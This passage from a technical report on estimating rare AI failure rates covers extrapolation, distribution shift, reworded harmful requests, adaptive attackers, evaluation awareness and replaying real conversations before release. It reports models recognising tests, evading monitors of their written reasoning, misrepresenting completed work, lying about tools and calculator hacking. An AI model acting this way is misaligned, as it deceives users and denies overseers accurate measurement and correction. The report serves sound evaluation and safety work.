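In the original tests of worst-query risk, the longest extrapolation was from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900. The aggregate-risk tests went up to a factor of 5,000, but only by repeating queries. The developer in the first section, who tests 3,000 queries and receives a billion a day, needs a factor of more than 300,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since that is only slightly further on a logarithmic plot. But the further the line is extended, the more a small bend in the tail throws off the forecast. At a billion queries, the line in the example gives 45%, while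 the normal curve through the same two points gives 14%.

### Kinds of query missing from the evaluation

More serious errors arise when the worst deployment queries are of a kind missing from the evaluation set. Suppose one query in 5,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about 20. If the evaluation misses the trick and the other queries follow the line in the example, the forecast is 1.7%, but the true worst-query risk is nearly 100%. No way of fitting the curve can correct this, because the ordinary queries' scores carry no information about the trick.

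Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on about 86,000 real prompts that the WildChat collection of chatbot conversations marks as toxic. Their target was an offensive word at the start of the reply. They fitted the line to 44 prompts at a time, for eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At each model's worst deployment size, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. The error showed no clear trend with model size.

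These figures are each model's worst result, and 44 prompts is a very small evaluation. The ten highest scores make up nearly a quarter of that set, but only the top 1% of a set of 1,000. Another test used similar prompts and deployments ten times as large as the evaluation. For one of the eleven models, forecasts were on average too low from 1,000 prompts, close from 5,000 and too high from 25,000, so a larger evaluation set does not guarantee a better forecast.

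### Whether the line describes the prompts or the model

Pernice and Aranguri object that the pattern may reflect the mix of prompts in a dataset more than the distribution of a model's outputs. The red-teaming experiment gives some support for this. In the case Jones and colleagues plot, the worst-query risk was higher and rose faster for queries written by Sonnet than for queries written by Haiku, even though the target model was the same.

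This means a developer can't apply the slope to another source of queries, or compare two models by slopes measured on different prompts. The forecast can still be right for the query distribution it came from.

The same queries can also give different tails for different models. Schwarzer and Niekum used this to train models for which the forecast is more accurate. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the gap between the forecast and the actual highest scores. Making the model riskier could also reduce this gap, so they blocked any part of the adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's score.

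The experiment used a small model instructed to keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was an optimised attack, so the evaluation sets usually contained none and the deployment sets usually contained several. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold. Training the model only to lower the risk reduced the error less than sixfold, though it lowered the risk by about as much as the first kind of training did.

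The first runs on the toxic prompts damaged the models so badly that most replies to ordinary questions were strings of asterisks. A version that limited how far the scores could move reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and left ordinary replies intact.

A model trained this way could also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The score in the password test covers only the first token, so the model could leak the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of two four-billion-parameter models, the original and the trained one. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token, and the trained model leaked it in none.

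## When the queries at deployment differ from those tested

A correct estimate for the test distribution, D, can be wrong for the distribution at deployment, D′. For example, one in 10 million queries from D might trigger a failure. If someone posts one of those queries on a popular forum, it could make up one in 1,000 queries the following week.

### How far the rate can move

Let c be the largest value of D′(x)/D(x) for any query, so that no query is more than c times as likely at deployment as in the test. Then

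rate at deployment = Σₓ D′(x) p(x) ≤ c × Σₓ D(x) p(x) = c × rate in the test

In the forum example, c is 10,000, so a rate of 10⁻⁷ could rise to 0.001. The rate rises by the full factor of c only if every query that can elicit the behaviour becomes c times as common. Rare failure rates are especially sensitive to changes in traffic, because this 10,000-fold rise requires only 0.1% of the traffic to change. A failure rate of 10%, by contrast, can rise at most tenfold.

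The bound gives no protection against queries that the test distribution could never produce, since D(x) is then zero and c is infinite. If such queries make up a share δ of deployment, and c now covers only the others, the bound becomes

rate at deployment ≤ c × rate in the test + δ

With 1% of traffic outside the test distribution, this limit is above 1% however low the measured rate was.

Nobody can calculate c directly for real conversations, because almost every conversation is unique. Evaluators can instead compare the shares of broad types of query.

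### Reweighting by query type

To reweight, the evaluator multiplies each type's failure rate by its share of deployment queries and adds up the results. Suppose 95% of test queries are chat questions, with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and 5% are agent tasks, with a rate of 1 in 1,000. The average rate is about 6 in 100,000. If agent tasks grow to 40% of use, the average becomes 0.6 × 0.00001 + 0.4 × 0.001, or about 41 in 100,000, which is nearly seven times higher even though the rate for each type is unchanged.

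The new estimate relies mostly on a small part of the test. About 5,000 of the 100,000 test queries would be agent tasks, with five failures among them. The Clopper–Pearson interval for their failure rate runs from 0.03% to 0.23%, which puts the deployment rate between about 14 and 94 in 100,000.

Reweighting also assumes that the failure rate within each type of query stays the same. This assumption may fail if agent tasks at deployment are longer than those in the test. Narrower types make it safer but leave fewer test queries in each.

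Reweighting can't account for a type of query that the test left out, because its failure rate is unknown. If voice calls make up 1% of deployment and nobody has tested them, they could add anywhere from 0 to 1,000 failures per 100,000 queries. By the rule of three, testing 300 voice calls without a failure would lower the 95% upper bound on that addition from 1,000 to about 10, and testing 3,000 without a failure would lower it to about 1.

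### One request in many wordings

Even a change of wording can change p(x) by several orders of magnitude. For their forecasts, Angell and colleagues used 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests, written by Grok-3. The versions generally kept the meaning and varied as requests do when different users ask the same thing. They were not jailbreaks. The table shows two of the requests, with the estimated probability of a harmful answer to the original and to the worst of its 25 rewrites.

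| Request | Model | Original | Worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to demean someone over their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| How to spread prejudice against foreigners | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

These rewrites mostly replaced a few words with near-synonyms or rearranged the sentence. The high estimates are better supported than the tiny ones, because plain sampling from the rewrites with the highest estimates gave consistent results.

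The worst of the 25 rewrites can dominate the average even though it is not typical. If users were equally likely to use the original wording of the second request or any of its 25 rewrites, Phi-4's average rate would be at least 0.19 / 26, or 0.7%. That is nearly 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. A benchmark that contains each request in only one wording therefore gives little information about any single request, even with 10,000 outputs for it. To estimate how a model handles a request, an evaluator should sample wordings as well as outputs.

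All 309 requests asked for something harmful, and safety training can lead a model to treat such requests as borderline. The experiment doesn't show whether wording matters as much when the queries are ordinary and the failure is, for example, a false claim that work is finished.

### Users who adapt to the answers

The forecasts in the previous section treat deployment queries as independent draws, but a person who wants a harmful answer reads each refusal and changes the next query in response. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse tests to adversaries who do not adapt and left adaptive ones to later work.

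An attacker might start with a query that has a probability of 0.0001 of eliciting a harmful answer, and learn enough from each refusal to double that probability on the next attempt. The chance of at least one harmful answer would then be 36% after 12 attempts and 93% after 14. If the probability stayed at 0.0001, 12 independent attempts would give a 0.12% chance.

The average rate over all queries, μ, is a poor guide to the rate for attackers. If attackers send a share a of all queries, their own rate per query can be as high as μ/a. If μ is one in a million and a is one in 10,000, that limit is 1%. An attacker who sends 100 messages could then expect one harmful answer, so every attacker could succeed even when the average rate is one in a million.

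That limit also requires data on how attackers behave towards the model being assessed. In a log from an older model, attackers are responding to what that model wrote. If the new model refuses in a different way, they will try different things. Angell and colleagues suggest using a user simulator, a model that writes the next message given the conversation so far, and extend their importance-sampling formula to several turns. The weight is the product of the model's probability ratios over all its turns. The probabilities of the user's turns cancel because the same simulator writes them in either case. They did not test this, and the estimate would only be as good as the simulator's imitation of a determined attacker.

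Red teams search for the worst query directly, which suits this threat better than any average over queries. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss others by searching the wrong kinds of prompt.

### Models that recognise a test

So far p(x) has stayed fixed while the queries changed. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, p(x) changes too, and reweighting the queries cannot correct the estimate. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 real queries, but recognises 99% of test queries and never fails on those, would have a measured failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

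Anthropic makes the same division when it discusses its automated audits. The implications of a failure in an audit depend on whether a similar situation could arise in deployment and whether the model would behave the same way outside the audit.

Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 can recognise tests. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also checked the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote during the conversations for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how it would be graded or overseen.

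| Source of conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations with a new final reply | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Its false alarms on real traffic mostly involved school assignments and users trying out the model. Being able to spot a test when asked is different from acting on it, so the first column doesn't show that the test results are wrong.

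Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Tests that models recognise therefore tend to underestimate the rate of such behaviour. An evaluator with access to the model's internals can suppress the awareness and measure again. The difference between the two rates gives some idea of the error.

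The problem persists in the newest models. According to Forkast, a trade publication, Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2, which reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. This evasion makes evaluation awareness harder to measure, because a monitor that reads the reasoning counts only the awareness that the model writes down. A lower count in some future model could mean that the model is less aware or that it writes down less of its awareness.

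### Replaying real conversations

Replaying real conversations, which Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation, addresses both problems. The queries come from recent use, and as the table shows, the model can hardly distinguish them from real use. The developer can also check the forecasts after release by running the same graders on the new model's traffic.

The next table shows six of the 20 behaviours tracked for GPT-5.4. The forecasts come from GPT-5.4's replies to conversations that users had with GPT-5.2. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

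| Behaviour | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low and predicted a fall when the rate tripled.

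Replay predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts. In the 13 cases where the rate of prohibited content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay was right in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. The difficult prompts had caused failures in earlier models, so they are far from a random sample of use.

Replay did not beat the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2. Replay came closer to the observed rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so they can't use replay only where it helps. Williams and colleagues fixed these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at the observed rates.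 An earlier set, made before the release, did not beat the simple forecast either.

They also separated the effect of changed queries from the effect of an imperfect simulation. They measured the simulation's effect by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own later traffic and comparing the simulated rates with those observed there. They measured the effect of the queries by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rates on the two sets of conversations. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation, where, for instance, tools behaved differently than in the real product. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

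Changes in the conversations between these two releases therefore mattered fairly little for the behaviours tracked. But both models served the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. The result also concerns fairly common failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

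Older and less representative conversations still gave useful forecasts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations that users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Outside evaluators can also use WildChat, while privacy usually prevents laboratories from sharing their users' conversations with them, as OpenAI notes.

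Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed, and an untested model with live access could do damage. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

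### Updating the estimate after release

Once real queries arrive, the developer can replace the assumed distribution with the observed one. For each query, the developer needs to record its type, the date, the versions of the model and judge, the sampling settings and the judge's verdict. With these records, the developer can tell whether the average rate changed because the mix of queries changed or because one type became riskier.

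Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far. This requires the developer to draw a random sample of the day's queries and estimate the elicitation probability p(x) for each. To save computation, the program can stop sampling outputs early for queries whose p(x) is unlikely to be among the highest.

A maximum can only rise, so a new record is not alarming in itself. Two different signals should prompt action:

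- The maximum crosses a level that the developer set before release, such as p = 0.1 for a serious harm. Action is then due even if the forecast predicted the rise.
- The maximum rises faster than a stable distribution would allow, which suggests that the queries or the model have changed.

In the forecasting example of the previous section, a worst-query risk above 8.8% among 100,000 queries would suggest such a change, because the forecast gives it a probability of only 5%. The developer can also check for a change without a forecast. If the developer samples the same number of independent queries each day and nothing changes, every day so far is equally likely to contain the highest value, so day t sets a new record with probability 1/t. After 100 days, the chance of two or more records in the next ten days is about 0.4%.

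Counts of failures can serve as an alarm in the same way. If a type of query normally produces ten failures a day, the probability of 20 or more in a day is about 0.35%. But a developer who set this alarm for ten such types would get about 13 false alarms a year, so they should investigate a single alarm before taking drastic action.

When incidents are serious enough, developers can stop using a model and retest it. OpenAI describes pausing internal use of a new long-running model after several incidents and turning the failures into new tests. Improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. However, the developer chose the test situations because the model had failed in them, so the failure rate on these tests doesn't estimate the rate at deployment. To estimate that rate, the developer still needs a random sample.

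An audit of randomly sampled replies can also miss new kinds of failure if they are rare. Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and assumed that their audit would notice any kind of failure that appeared at least ten times. A failure with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 replies would appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found no new kind of failure, but it could have missed one with a much lower rate.

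The number of outputs a developer can judge sets a similar limit. At a billion queries a day, judging one in 1,000 takes a million calls to the judge and finds, on average, one real case of a one-in-a-million failure. Estimating p(x) for 1,000 queries with 1,000 outputs each takes another million calls. The developer can reduce the number of calls by first judging the conversations most likely to contain failures. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select conversations worth evaluating. To estimate the failure rate from such a selection, the developer must record each conversation's probability of being selected and weight each failure found by the inverse of that probability, as in importance sampling.

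Privacy protections also leave gaps in the test data. The ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues replayed came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and did not include temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments or use through other companies' software. If people in the excluded groups use the model differently, their queries are in effect untested types, and no amount of data from other users can give the failure rate for them. OpenAI also removed the identifiers that link conversations to accounts, which protects users but makes it harder to follow an attacker who starts a new conversation after each refusal.
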